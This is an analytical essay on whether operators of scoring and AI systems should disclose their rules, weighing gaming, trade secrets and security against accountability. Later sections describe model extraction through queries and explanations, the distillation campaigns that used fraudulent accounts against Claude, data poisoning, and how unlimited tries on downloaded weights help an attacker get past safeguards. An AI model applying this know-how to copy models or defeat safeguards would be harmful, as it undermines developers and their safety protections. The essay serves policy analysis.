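An employer can cheat an auditor by leaving rejected applicants out of a file, but operators more often worry about cheating by the people their systems score. If claimants know what triggers a check, dishonest ones can avoid the trigger. HMRC made this argument against Elsbury and lost because it had brought no evidence. The British register lets authorities keep the details of fraud checks vague so that people can't use them to avoid the checks.

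The argument needs five premises:

1. The disclosure tells people something they did not already know.
2. People can change what the system measures for less than they gain by changing it.
3. The change leaves their real condition as it was.
4. The operator can't adapt the system to the change.
5. The loss from cheating is greater than the gain in accountability.

If one of these premises is false for a particular disclosure, the argument gives no reason to withhold it. They can all hold for one detail of a system and fail for another, so "people will game it" is rarely a good reason to withhold everything.

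### A model of gaming

Researchers call the problem *strategic classification*, after a 2015 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, but if schools based admissions on it, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

In the model, the operator moves first and publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people. Each person has real characteristics *x* and can present different ones, *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The person chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of

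*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by being accepted and will make changes to get accepted if their total burden is less than 2. The operator wants to judge people by *x* but sees only *y*.

Suppose passing is worth 500 euros, and raising a score by one point without any real improvement costs 100 euros. The threshold is 60 points, and people whose real score is at least 60 deserve to pass. There are 100 people in each one-point band on both sides of the threshold.

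If the operator publishes the whole rule, anyone less than 5 points short will move. Someone with 57 points spends 300 euros to gain 500.

Suppose the operator publishes only a list of ten features, two of which count, and each person has time to change one. A person who picks a feature at random succeeds one time in five, so an attempt is worth 0.2 × 500 = 100 euros on average. That exceeds the cost of the attempt only for people less than 1 point short.

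| What people know | Who tries | How many pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rule | 500 people, up to 5 points short | 500 |
| Ten features, two of which count | 100 people, up to 1 point short | About 20 |

That is a big difference, and it is the best argument for withholding the weights. But it assumes that people judge a gamble by its average result, that every feature costs the same to change, and that nobody can try twice. If people could change several features, someone half a point short could change nine of the ten for 450 euros and be certain of changing one that counts.

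People can often guess which features matter, though the example also assumes they can't. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that after a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. They guessed that owning a television would make them look less poor, without having to see a formula.

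Most importantly, the secret must not leak. If people learn about the two features, all 500 can cheat again, and the operator may not notice for some time. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

### Colombia's poverty score

The best-known evidence from a real benefits system comes from Colombia. From 1994 to 2003, municipalities interviewed households for a "Census of the Poor", and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover studied the records of about 18 million people.

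Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, there was no clear gap between the number of families scoring just under the threshold and the number scoring just over it. From 1998, many more families scored just under it, and the gap grew until 2003.

The researchers considered innocent explanations. The formula doesn't produce a jump at 47 by itself. A recession in 1999 might have made more people poor, but that wouldn't explain a jump at exactly 47 points. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 asked similar questions, and the scores calculated from them showed no jump.

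Most of the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so the cheating must have mainly involved changing the answers. The researchers flagged about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to other people's. Of these, 97 percent were below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, who all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

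By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Some of them may have needed help that the formula would have denied them, so not all of this money was necessarily wasted.

This is strong evidence that disclosing a formula can lead to large-scale cheating. But most of the cheating the researchers identified seems to have been by officials, who could edit the records and had elections to win. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. A claimant who reads a formula can't enter 45,000 interviews into the records. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid their belongings or borrowed children, but don't measure how common this was.

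The officials had also used the system to win votes before they had the formula. At first many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and municipalities held more interviews around elections. When voters learned that they needed a low score, changing scores became the better way to win votes, and the formula made this easier.

The case also shows a benefit of disclosure, because the researchers investigated the cheating by using the same formula to recalculate the scores. They found four municipalities with whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced. The jump at 47 was slightly smaller in places with more newspaper readers or community organisations. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that the worst arrangement may be one where the officials who enter the data have the formula and nobody who might check their work does.

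In 2003 the government started a second census with new questions and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found that individuals manipulated the second census too, so secrecy did not end the problem.

### An experiment in Kenya

Colombia had no comparison group of municipalities whose officials never saw the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran an experiment in Nairobi with a comparison group, described in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They put an app on 1,557 people's phones to record phone use, much as lending apps in Kenya do to set credit limits.

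In some weeks the researchers paid people to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change each one. Later they offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if the app guessed that they were, say, high-income earners. Everyone saw this offer, and the researchers randomly chose some people to also see the formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts.

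They also tested two kinds of formula. A standard one gives most weight to whatever best predicted income before anyone had a reason to cheat. A *strategy-robust* one takes into account how people will respond. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by *m* units costs a person ½*cm*², where *c* is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. If the formula pays *b* for each unit, the person gains *bm* − ½*cm*², which is greatest when

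*m* = *b*/*c*

For example, the standard income formula subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent. Texts are easy to change (*c* is about 0.035), so the model predicts that a typical person will send about 11 fewer a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035). The formula added 0.625 cents for every call made, but calls are harder to change (*c* = 0.48), so the model predicts only about one more call. The robust formula cut the deduction to 0.107 cents per text, which reduces the predicted change to 3 texts, and left the amount added per call almost the same.

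The table shows the typical error in what the app paid people, averaged over several formulas for income, intelligence and other characteristics:

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased the error by 23 percent. Switching from a hidden standard formula to a published robust one would increase it by 9.3 percent, plus or minus about 8 points. So careful design removed more than half of the error that disclosure added, though probably not all of it.

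The experiment supports the premise that disclosure gives people new information. When the formula was hidden, people had to guess how a high earner uses a phone, and they tended to guess wrong. In that case, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when people could see it.

The size of the effect elsewhere is harder to estimate. The formulas were poor even without cheating, because phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income. Only a few dollars were at stake, and people had less than a week to respond. They would probably try harder for a loan or a benefit. But Björkegren and colleagues argued in 2020 that comparisons like theirs overstate the harm from disclosure, because a real hidden formula can leak.

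The researchers also made the formula unusually easy to use. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example of what people saw: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Few benefit claimants could work out a formula this practical from a page of source code, although an adviser could write one for them.

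### When the change is real

Some people respond to a published rule by doing what the operator wanted. A borrower who learns that late payments count and starts paying on time becomes a better risk. Others game the rule, for example by opening several credit cards because the score rewards it, which makes them no more likely to repay the loan. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) have this kind of gaming in mind in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*.

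One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the operator would want everyone to make the change. Suppose the invented benefits office gives a higher risk score to people who declare their income late. If publishing this leads more people to declare on time, the office will have fewer overpayments to recover, so it would be odd to keep the rule secret. If the score were instead lower for people who used a particular web browser, publishing that would only make people switch browsers.

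Statistical scores are more exposed to cheating than rules based on law, because a model picks up anything that predicts the outcome, including features that don't affect it. Once those features are disclosed, people can change them, which makes them less predictive. The operator then loses accuracy, though a person turned down because of their browser might feel that the model should never have used that feature.

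### How an operator can adapt

In the invented example, the operator could publish a threshold of 65 instead of 60. People whose real score is below 60 would have to spend more than 500 euros to reach 65, so they wouldn't try. People with a real score between 60 and 65 would pay to move up. The people who passed would then be exactly those who deserved to.

But those 500 deserving people would spend an average of 250 euros each, or 125,000 in total, to get something they were already entitled to. Researchers call this the *social burden*, and it can be unequal. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups that face different costs. If a point costs poorer applicants 200 euros instead of 100, a poorer applicant with a real score of 62 would need 600 euros to reach 65 and would give up. A gap that size is realistic. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming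 ability found gaming about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

Random checks do less harm to honest people, if a check can reveal someone's real score. Say the operator keeps the threshold at 60, checks 10 percent of those who pass, takes the 500 euros back from anyone caught cheating and fines them 2,000 euros. The average penalty for cheating is 0.1 × 2,500 = 250 euros, so cheating pays only for people less than 2.5 points short. If the operator checks 20 percent, cheating pays for nobody. The operator can publish the rate, since knowing it doesn't help anyone avoid a check. But honest people have to go through checks too, and a heavy fine is cruel if inspectors mistake an error for a lie.

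Another option is to make the rule partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies published rules that give each person a probability of acceptance. If this probability rose evenly from 0 at 57 points to 1 at 63, each extra point would be worth 500 ÷ 6, or about 83 euros. Since a point costs 100 euros, nobody would cheat. About 75 people who deserved to pass would fail, and about 75 who did not would pass by luck. The total of about 150 mistakes is far below 500, but few authorities would want to explain to someone who failed that chance had decided the result.

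Operators can also rely on features that people can't easily change, such as dates of birth in official records. Cnaf's published weights include one for having a child over 19 at home. A family can't change the child's age, and hiding the child would be a false declaration, which Cnaf could punish. But the features that are hardest to fake are often the ones that people find most unfair. Age had the most influence in Rotterdam's model, and people can't change their age. Dropping every feature that people can change also discards information, and Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that this sometimes made predictions worse.

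Many companies keep their formula secret and retrain it regularly to keep up with changes in behaviour. In the same researchers' simulations, about four rounds of retraining made a standard formula nearly as good as the robust one. With further rounds it got worse, and for predicting intelligence it eventually did worse than with no retraining. Retraining also requires data on new outcomes, and a lender may have to wait a year to find out who has repaid.

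### Who learns a secret rule

Secrecy may only change who is able to cheat. In the invented example with ten features, a person who is 3 points short has no reason to cheat, because it would cost 300 euros for an average gain of 100. If they knew which two features count, they would make a profit of 200 euros, so they would pay an adviser almost that much for the information. An adviser with hundreds of clients could work out which features count by comparing their results.

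A secret rule tends to favour people who can afford advice or who know an official. An honest applicant who has neither may be rejected for something easy to fix, such as a missing document.

Outsiders sometimes pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues describe a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the company SCHUFA's secret credit score. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates the same process with people who watch a hidden rule's decisions and gradually work out which of several rules is in use. If the rule can be identified from its decisions, people who see enough of them will know it as well as if the operator had published it. How long a secret lasts therefore depends partly on how many decisions people can see. A score used on millions of households every month gives them many more chances to learn than one used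 on a few hundred applicants a year.

### When secrecy makes decisions less accurate

One might expect that secrecy at least makes decisions more accurate for as long as it lasts. Ghalme and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. They define the *price of opacity* as

price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess about the rule − error when they respond to the actual rule

If the price is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

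Suppose the operator has raised the threshold to 65 to allow for cheating but keeps it secret. Applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 64. People with a real score between 60 and 64 raise their score to 64, while people between 64 and 65 think they are safe and do nothing. All 500 of them deserve to pass but fail. The applicants' guess was off by one point, so the guessed rule and the real one disagree only about scores between 64 and 65. But the number of wrong decisions is five times the number of people whose real scores are in that range, because everyone between 60 and 64 moved into it.

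If they had guessed 66, the result would have been less bad. Most would have gone slightly higher than necessary and passed, and only the 100 people between 60 and 61 would have found it too expensive.

The mistake arises because the operator set the threshold for people who know the rule and then didn't tell them the rule. If it had left the threshold at 60 and kept that secret, and people had guessed 59, every decision would have been right. The price of opacity can therefore also be negative, as the researchers acknowledge. Their result is a warning against designing a rule to resist gaming and then hiding it as an extra precaution.

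They also tested the idea on a large set of loan requests. Secrecy most harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an operator who keeps changing the rule. People don't know the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. Hiding the current rule can also lead to worse decisions in this case, because it makes people's responses harder to predict. This is a mathematical result, and nobody seems to have tested it on a real lender or benefits office.

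### Publishing part of the rule

Operators can publish partial information about their rules. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study an operator who publishes several possible rules, one of which is the real one. In their example, a company announces that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both are prepared either way, but someone who is good at only one has to learn the other or risk being tested on it.

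The researchers assume that people are cautious and will change something only if it gets them accepted under every possible rule. They tried this on artificial data designed to show the effect:

| What the operator publishes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| One rule, designed as if nobody would cheat | 62.9% |
| One rule, designed to allow for cheating | 88.4% |
| Two possible rules | 94.5% |
| Three possible rules | 99.2% |

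More ambiguity isn't always better. In a second artificial dataset, the burden on people who deserved to pass fell as the operator added possible rules, then rose as it added more. On real employment data with simulated cheating, accuracy was usually best at some middle level of ambiguity.

What the operator hides also matters. Many authorities would probably prefer to publish the criteria and keep only the threshold secret. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, in their model, hiding the threshold has only a limited effect. In the invented example, if the operator says the threshold is between 60 and 65, cautious people will aim for 65, just as they would if it had published 65. The main difference is that if the real threshold is 60, deserving people who score at least 60 but can't raise their scores to 65 will still pass. Hiding which weights apply can have a larger effect, because people then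 have to satisfy several rules at once.

These results depend heavily on how cautious people are. The people in the ten-feature example were willing to bet on a one-in-five chance, and real applicants probably include both people who would take that bet and more cautious people who wouldn't. All the cheating in the study was simulated.

Outsiders can check a list of possible rules more easily than a vague description. If the operator rejects someone who meets all the published rules, the list was false.

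### Where the case for secrecy is strongest

The argument is strongest for the thresholds that decide whom an authority checks. Suppose a tax authority checks every claim above 50,000 pounds and 1 percent of the rest. A company planning a false claim for 60,000 pounds could claim 49,900 instead if it knew the threshold. It would give up 10,100 pounds but reduce its chance of being checked from 100 percent to 1 percent.

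Nearly all the premises hold here. The company didn't know the number, it can change its claim by typing a different figure, and the new claim is just as false as the old one. The authority might notice a cluster of claims just under 50,000, like the one at 47 in Colombia, and move the threshold. But if it had to publish the new threshold, the cluster would move too. Hardt and colleagues accept that good decisions may sometimes require secrecy, and this looks like such a case.

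Publishing the threshold would also add fairly little accountability. A company would learn why the authority had checked it, but not whether the authority had treated its claim correctly. Elsbury's evidence about small firms that gave up their tax relief suggests that checks can still do harm, so people have good reason to ask how many checks find nothing wrong and which kinds of company are checked. The authority can answer both questions without revealing the threshold.

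The same is true of most other information about the system. A company with a false claim can't work out the threshold from knowing that the authority uses a statistical score, who supplied it or how it was tested. It is less clear whether to disclose the list of features, since a cheat may be able to guess what to do about each one. Even the threshold may not stay secret for long if advisers submit hundreds of claims a year and see which ones the authority questions. An authority that wants to deter them will need to raise the 1 percent as well.

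The law already sets out who qualifies for the discount that Spain's BOSCO program handles, so a cheat should learn very little from the code unless it contains an exploitable error. The program also checks applicants against official records, which are much harder to change than a figure on a form. The first two premises are therefore weak for a program like BOSCO, but strong for the tax authority's threshold. Civio has already found errors in BOSCO that harm applicants.

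Few cases are as clear as these two, because nobody has measured both the harm and the benefit of disclosure for the same system. Camacho and Conover estimated the cost of the cheating in Colombia, but not of the wrongful refusals that a published formula might have helped families contest. The Kenyan experiment measured errors in payments, and its participants had no decisions to appeal.

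## The trade-secret and security objections

Operators also worry that rivals might copy a system and that attackers might break into it. Companies often merge these two worries. One developer told Wan and colleagues that it withheld specific numbers because they could expose trade secrets and let attackers find weaknesses through reverse engineering. But a detail that would help a rival build a good system may be useless to an attacker looking for weaknesses in this one, and vice versa.

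### What counts as a trade secret

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret only if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

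American law has similar conditions. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), trade secrecy has become the default way to protect algorithms in the United States, partly because copyright and patents protect them poorly. It adds that most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even for information that may not qualify.

The developer of the American health score would have struggled to claim its choice of label as a trade secret, because predicting cost was common in the industry. A collection of medical records that a company spent years licensing and cleaning would qualify much more easily. A bad error rate is an odd case because hiding it may be worth a lot to the company, whose customers might leave if they knew, but a rival can't use it to build anything.

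The European Parliament and Council also limited this protection by making it lawful to acquire a company's secret through independent discovery, or by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product. A contract can restrict this.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy claims should be scrutinized, because a company may make them to avoid criticism. They also distinguish the company's loss from society's. A rival that copies a system may discourage others from investing in new ones, but a rival that improves on it benefits society. If a system's errors fall much more heavily on some groups than on others, Cofone and Strandburg would require the company to disclose more unless it can show why it should not.

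### Where the value lies

A company can lose a lot without publishing any code. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to prepare the training data for a medical model, only one works well, and each costs 2 million euros to try. A rival trying them in random order will need 10.5 attempts on average, or 21 million euros. If the first company publishes one sentence naming the method that worked, the rival needs one attempt and saves 19 million euros on average.

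Single numbers can also reveal more than they seem to. One developer told Wan and colleagues that it kept its training computation secret because competitors could combine that figure with others to get an idea of its approach. This is plausible. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

If a company discloses that it used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, anyone can calculate that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. They still won't know which texts those tokens came from, which is probably the more valuable information.

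The commercial risk depends on the level of detail:

| Level | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Category | Very little, since rivals usually know what kind of system it is |
| Identity | Buy from the same supplier or build on the same base model |
| Training details | Skip failed experiments, or license the same data |
| Decision logic | With the parameters, run the model without paying to train it |
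| Test results | Advertise to customers whom the system serves badly |

*Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the law firm Steptoe's advice to developers, lists model weights, training datasets and methods, and system prompts among the assets most worth protecting. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) values weights by their training cost, which it puts at tens of millions of dollars for commercial models. System prompts seem less valuable than the other assets, since xAI publishes Grok's.

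A company occasionally has good reason to hide the name of its base model. When Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, Cursor's competitors learned it too, and they could download the same base model. But the name had been visible in Cursor's own interface, and competitors still didn't have the training that Cursor had added.

The trade-secret objection is weakest for written rules for a public benefit. The law already contains most of them, and the authority isn't selling the program that applies them, which is partly why Spain's Supreme Court gave little weight to the state's copyright in BOSCO. Private suppliers to public bodies have a better argument, since they may sell the same product to dozens of other authorities.

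### A refused phone contract

The main European ruling on trade secrets and automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic behind the assessment. The firm had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to say nothing more. It lost in October 2019 but still gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision.

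CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. He thought that the firm had to give her at least:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data got the same value

He also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the firm told her. The Vienna court had reason to doubt the firm, which had sent CK information showing that she had very good credit even though its actual assessment had led to a refusal.

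The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the General Data Protection Regulation required. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice answered that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A detailed description of every step is not enough, and neither is a complex formula by itself, because most people can't understand it. The company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

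An invented credit score shows why this can be more useful than the formula:

score = 40 + 0.5 × age − 12 × moves in the last five years + value for the district

The lender refuses anyone who scores below 50. A woman of 30, with two moves on file and a district value of 10, scores 40 + 15 − 24 + 10 = 41. If the lender sends her only the formula, she can't tell what went wrong. If it writes, "We have two moves on file for you, and with one you would have scored 53", she may notice that she has moved only once and ask for a correction. She still won't know the weight for age or the values for other districts.

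The person receiving the explanation also can't tell whether it is true. The judges held that if a company believes the information a person is entitled to contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. They also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

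The ruling did not decide whether Dun & Bradstreet's formula was a trade secret, and it left the Vienna court to apply the answer. The right belongs to the affected person, so a journalist can't use it to get the details of someone else's score. It also covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a benefits office could argue that it doesn't apply because an officer makes the final choice.

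### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can put enough questions to a model can often copy it. Suppose a lender's website returns exact scores for invented applicants, and an outsider tries three:

| Years at address | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |

If the score is a simple weighted sum, it must be 20 + 4 × years − 15 × missed payments. The outsider can work out the whole formula from three requests, and would need 18 for a weighted sum with 17 inputs. If the website only approves or refuses people, the outsider needs many more requests to find where the answer changes.

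More complicated models take longer to copy, and the copies are usually imperfect. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which researchers closely copied decision trees and neural networks, in some cases without any real data to query them with. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) also describes attacks that extract training data and attacks that target prompts.

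Explanations make a model easier to copy. If the lender tells an applicant that each extra year adds 4 points and each missed payment subtracts 15, one explanation contains every weight. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations of this type, called gradients, which state how much the output would change with a small change to each input. They proved that for a simple neural network with *d* inputs and *h* internal units, a copier needs roughly *h* log *h* requests with gradients, but at least about *d* × *h* without them. For 1,000 inputs and 100 units, that means hundreds of requests instead of 100,000, ignoring constant factors. In an experiment with handwritten digits, their copy reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 requests for gradients, while a copy made from plain answers needed 1,000.

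The judges in CK's case suggested what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a slightly different person who would have got a different result. Such explanations also reveal something about the model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, a copy built from 1,000 requests with counterfactuals agreed with the original model about 93 percent of the time.

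But CK would get one explanation, about her own data. A rival trying to copy the model needs hundreds or thousands, preferably about applicants it has invented. The legal right to an explanation is therefore a small risk for most companies, unless many applicants pool their explanations. A website that explains unlimited invented cases is a much bigger risk, but the company can limit requests. Other defences are less reliable. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which slightly distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Turning explanations off helps only partly, because copiers can construct their own from the model's answers.

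### The distillation dispute

The most valuable models now leak through ordinary customer access, because customers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen further.

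In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude on a far larger scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders would need its account records to check them. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

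China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That description is hard to dispute. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and the American agencies also accept that the technique has legitimate uses.

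It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet its models are among China's strongest. That is weak evidence against the importance of distillation, since Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and the later advisory accuses DeepSeek of also using other companies' models. According to AsiaOne, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

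Whether distillation breaks trade-secret law is also disputed. Sokhansanj thinks it very unlikely under current American law, because the answers go to anyone with an account and the copier never sees the weights. In the closest precedent he found, an appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website, but that case involved a proprietary database. Using fake accounts to get around a ban may break computer-crime law instead. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposite theory, that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner chose to make available only through controlled access.

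American courts have had little chance to decide whether extracting data from a company's AI misappropriates its trade secrets. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes a suit in which one company made this claim against a competitor. Sokhansanj mentions a lawsuit over a similar claim that the parties settled before any ruling on the merits.

The accused companies needed accounts rather than documents, so withholding a model card or a training summary would not have stopped them. Documentation could still help competitors, since a rival that had both the outputs and the training recipe might do even better. But a company that sells millions of answers a day can't easily argue that publishing one more page about its training data is the main threat to its business.

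Attempts to stop distillation may also make it harder for researchers to test models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Researchers who test a model's identity or bias also send large numbers of repetitive questions, so a company could mistake them for distillers. The researchers would then be measuring altered answers that ordinary customers never get.

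### When a design can be public

The classic reply to the security objection dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this history to AI.

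Kerckhoffs' principle allows secrets. A modern cipher has a public design and a secret key, often a random 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so knowing the design doesn't help an attacker guess the right one. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it in seconds.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and designers who expect secrecy to protect them may not look for it. A public design lets other people find flaws and report them. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publication improves security only if people study the code and developers fix what they find. Publishing the code of an obscure municipal program may attract no helpful readers.

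The principle fits BOSCO fairly well, since its rules are mostly in the law and its sensitive data are stored separately, but it fits a fraud filter badly. The tax authority's threshold of 50,000 pounds works a little like a key, because the authority can keep that number secret and publish the rest of the procedure. But it is a very weak key, because the number of plausible thresholds is limited.

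Hall and colleagues see the same difficulty with the measures a system is built to optimise. Publishing these measures can make the system less useful because people will game them, and the researchers know of no good parallel in computer security. But hiding them leaves outsiders with a very incomplete picture.

Publishing a weakness in a language model's safeguards before there is a fix is riskier than it would be for most software, because the weakness is harder to repair. Developers can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update. A model's refusal to help with something dangerous is spread across its parameters, so there may be no faulty line to correct. The developer can add a filter or train the model further, but can't be sure that a differently worded request won't get past the safeguard.

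### Names, defences and parameters

A general warning about "security" does not distinguish between disclosures with very different risks:

| What the operator discloses | How it could help an attacker | What the operator can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Names and versions of components | Look up known flaws | Install a corrected version |
| Defences, such as filters and alarm settings | Stay just outside what they catch | Change the settings |
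| A trained model's parameters | Try attacks without limits, or train the safeguards out | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |

Naming a component mostly saves attackers time, since they can often identify it by testing. The danger is greatest after a flaw is published and before the operator updates the software. If an authority never updates its software, hiding the version number won't protect it for long.

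Disclosing training sources carries a similar risk. Some developers told Wan and colleagues that they keep their sources secret to prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer will collect it. This is a stronger reason to hide which small websites a developer will copy next month than to hide what it copied two years ago, unless it plans to return to the same sites. Hiding the largest sites offers less protection because anyone can guess that the developer will use them.

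Revealing a defence can do more damage, depending on how much detail is given. An attacker learns little from "we filter requests about weapons", which most people would assume anyway, but the exact list of blocked words would show them which words to avoid.

Publishing parameters is the most serious case because it is permanent and removes the operator's control. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. If a service blocks an account after 100 suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. Someone who has downloaded the model can make 500,000 attempts overnight and has a more than 99 percent chance. But an attacker with 24,000 accounts, like the distillers Anthropic described, could make 2.4 million attempts through the service, so keeping the parameters secret helps only if the operator also controls access.

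For a small statistical score, there are no safeguards to remove. Publishing Cnaf's weights raises questions about gaming, not about misuse of the model.

### Delay, redaction and evidence of harm

Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw first and publish it once there has been time for a fix. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, keeps the benefits of publication while giving attackers less time to exploit the flaw.

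Operators could do the same with their own systems. A tax authority could publish last year's thresholds after changing them, and a company could name the exact version of a model when it retires that version. The delay matters little to someone contesting an old decision, because they need the old version. Cnaf did the reverse when it published its current weights but not those of the retired model. Delay does less to protect a system that barely changes. Most of the inputs to Rotterdam's model stayed the same for years, so an old copy would have revealed a good deal about the new one.

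Alternatively, an operator could redact some details, such as by naming the supplier and the model family but withholding the version until it has installed an update. Readers then cannot match the system to a test report, so the operator should state that the version is withheld and give a date for disclosing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks.

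Attackers rarely reveal what they read first, so it is hard to establish whether a published model card or register entry has ever led to an attack. The well-documented leaks happened in other ways. Distillers used customer accounts, and Rotterdam sent journalists a web page with people's records hidden in it. The expert warnings about BOSCO and the statement to Wan and colleagues about reverse engineering described what an attacker might do. None of this shows that documentation is harmless. An operator who wants to withhold a detail could make a stronger case by naming the attack that disclosure would enable and explaining why an update wouldn't prevent it.

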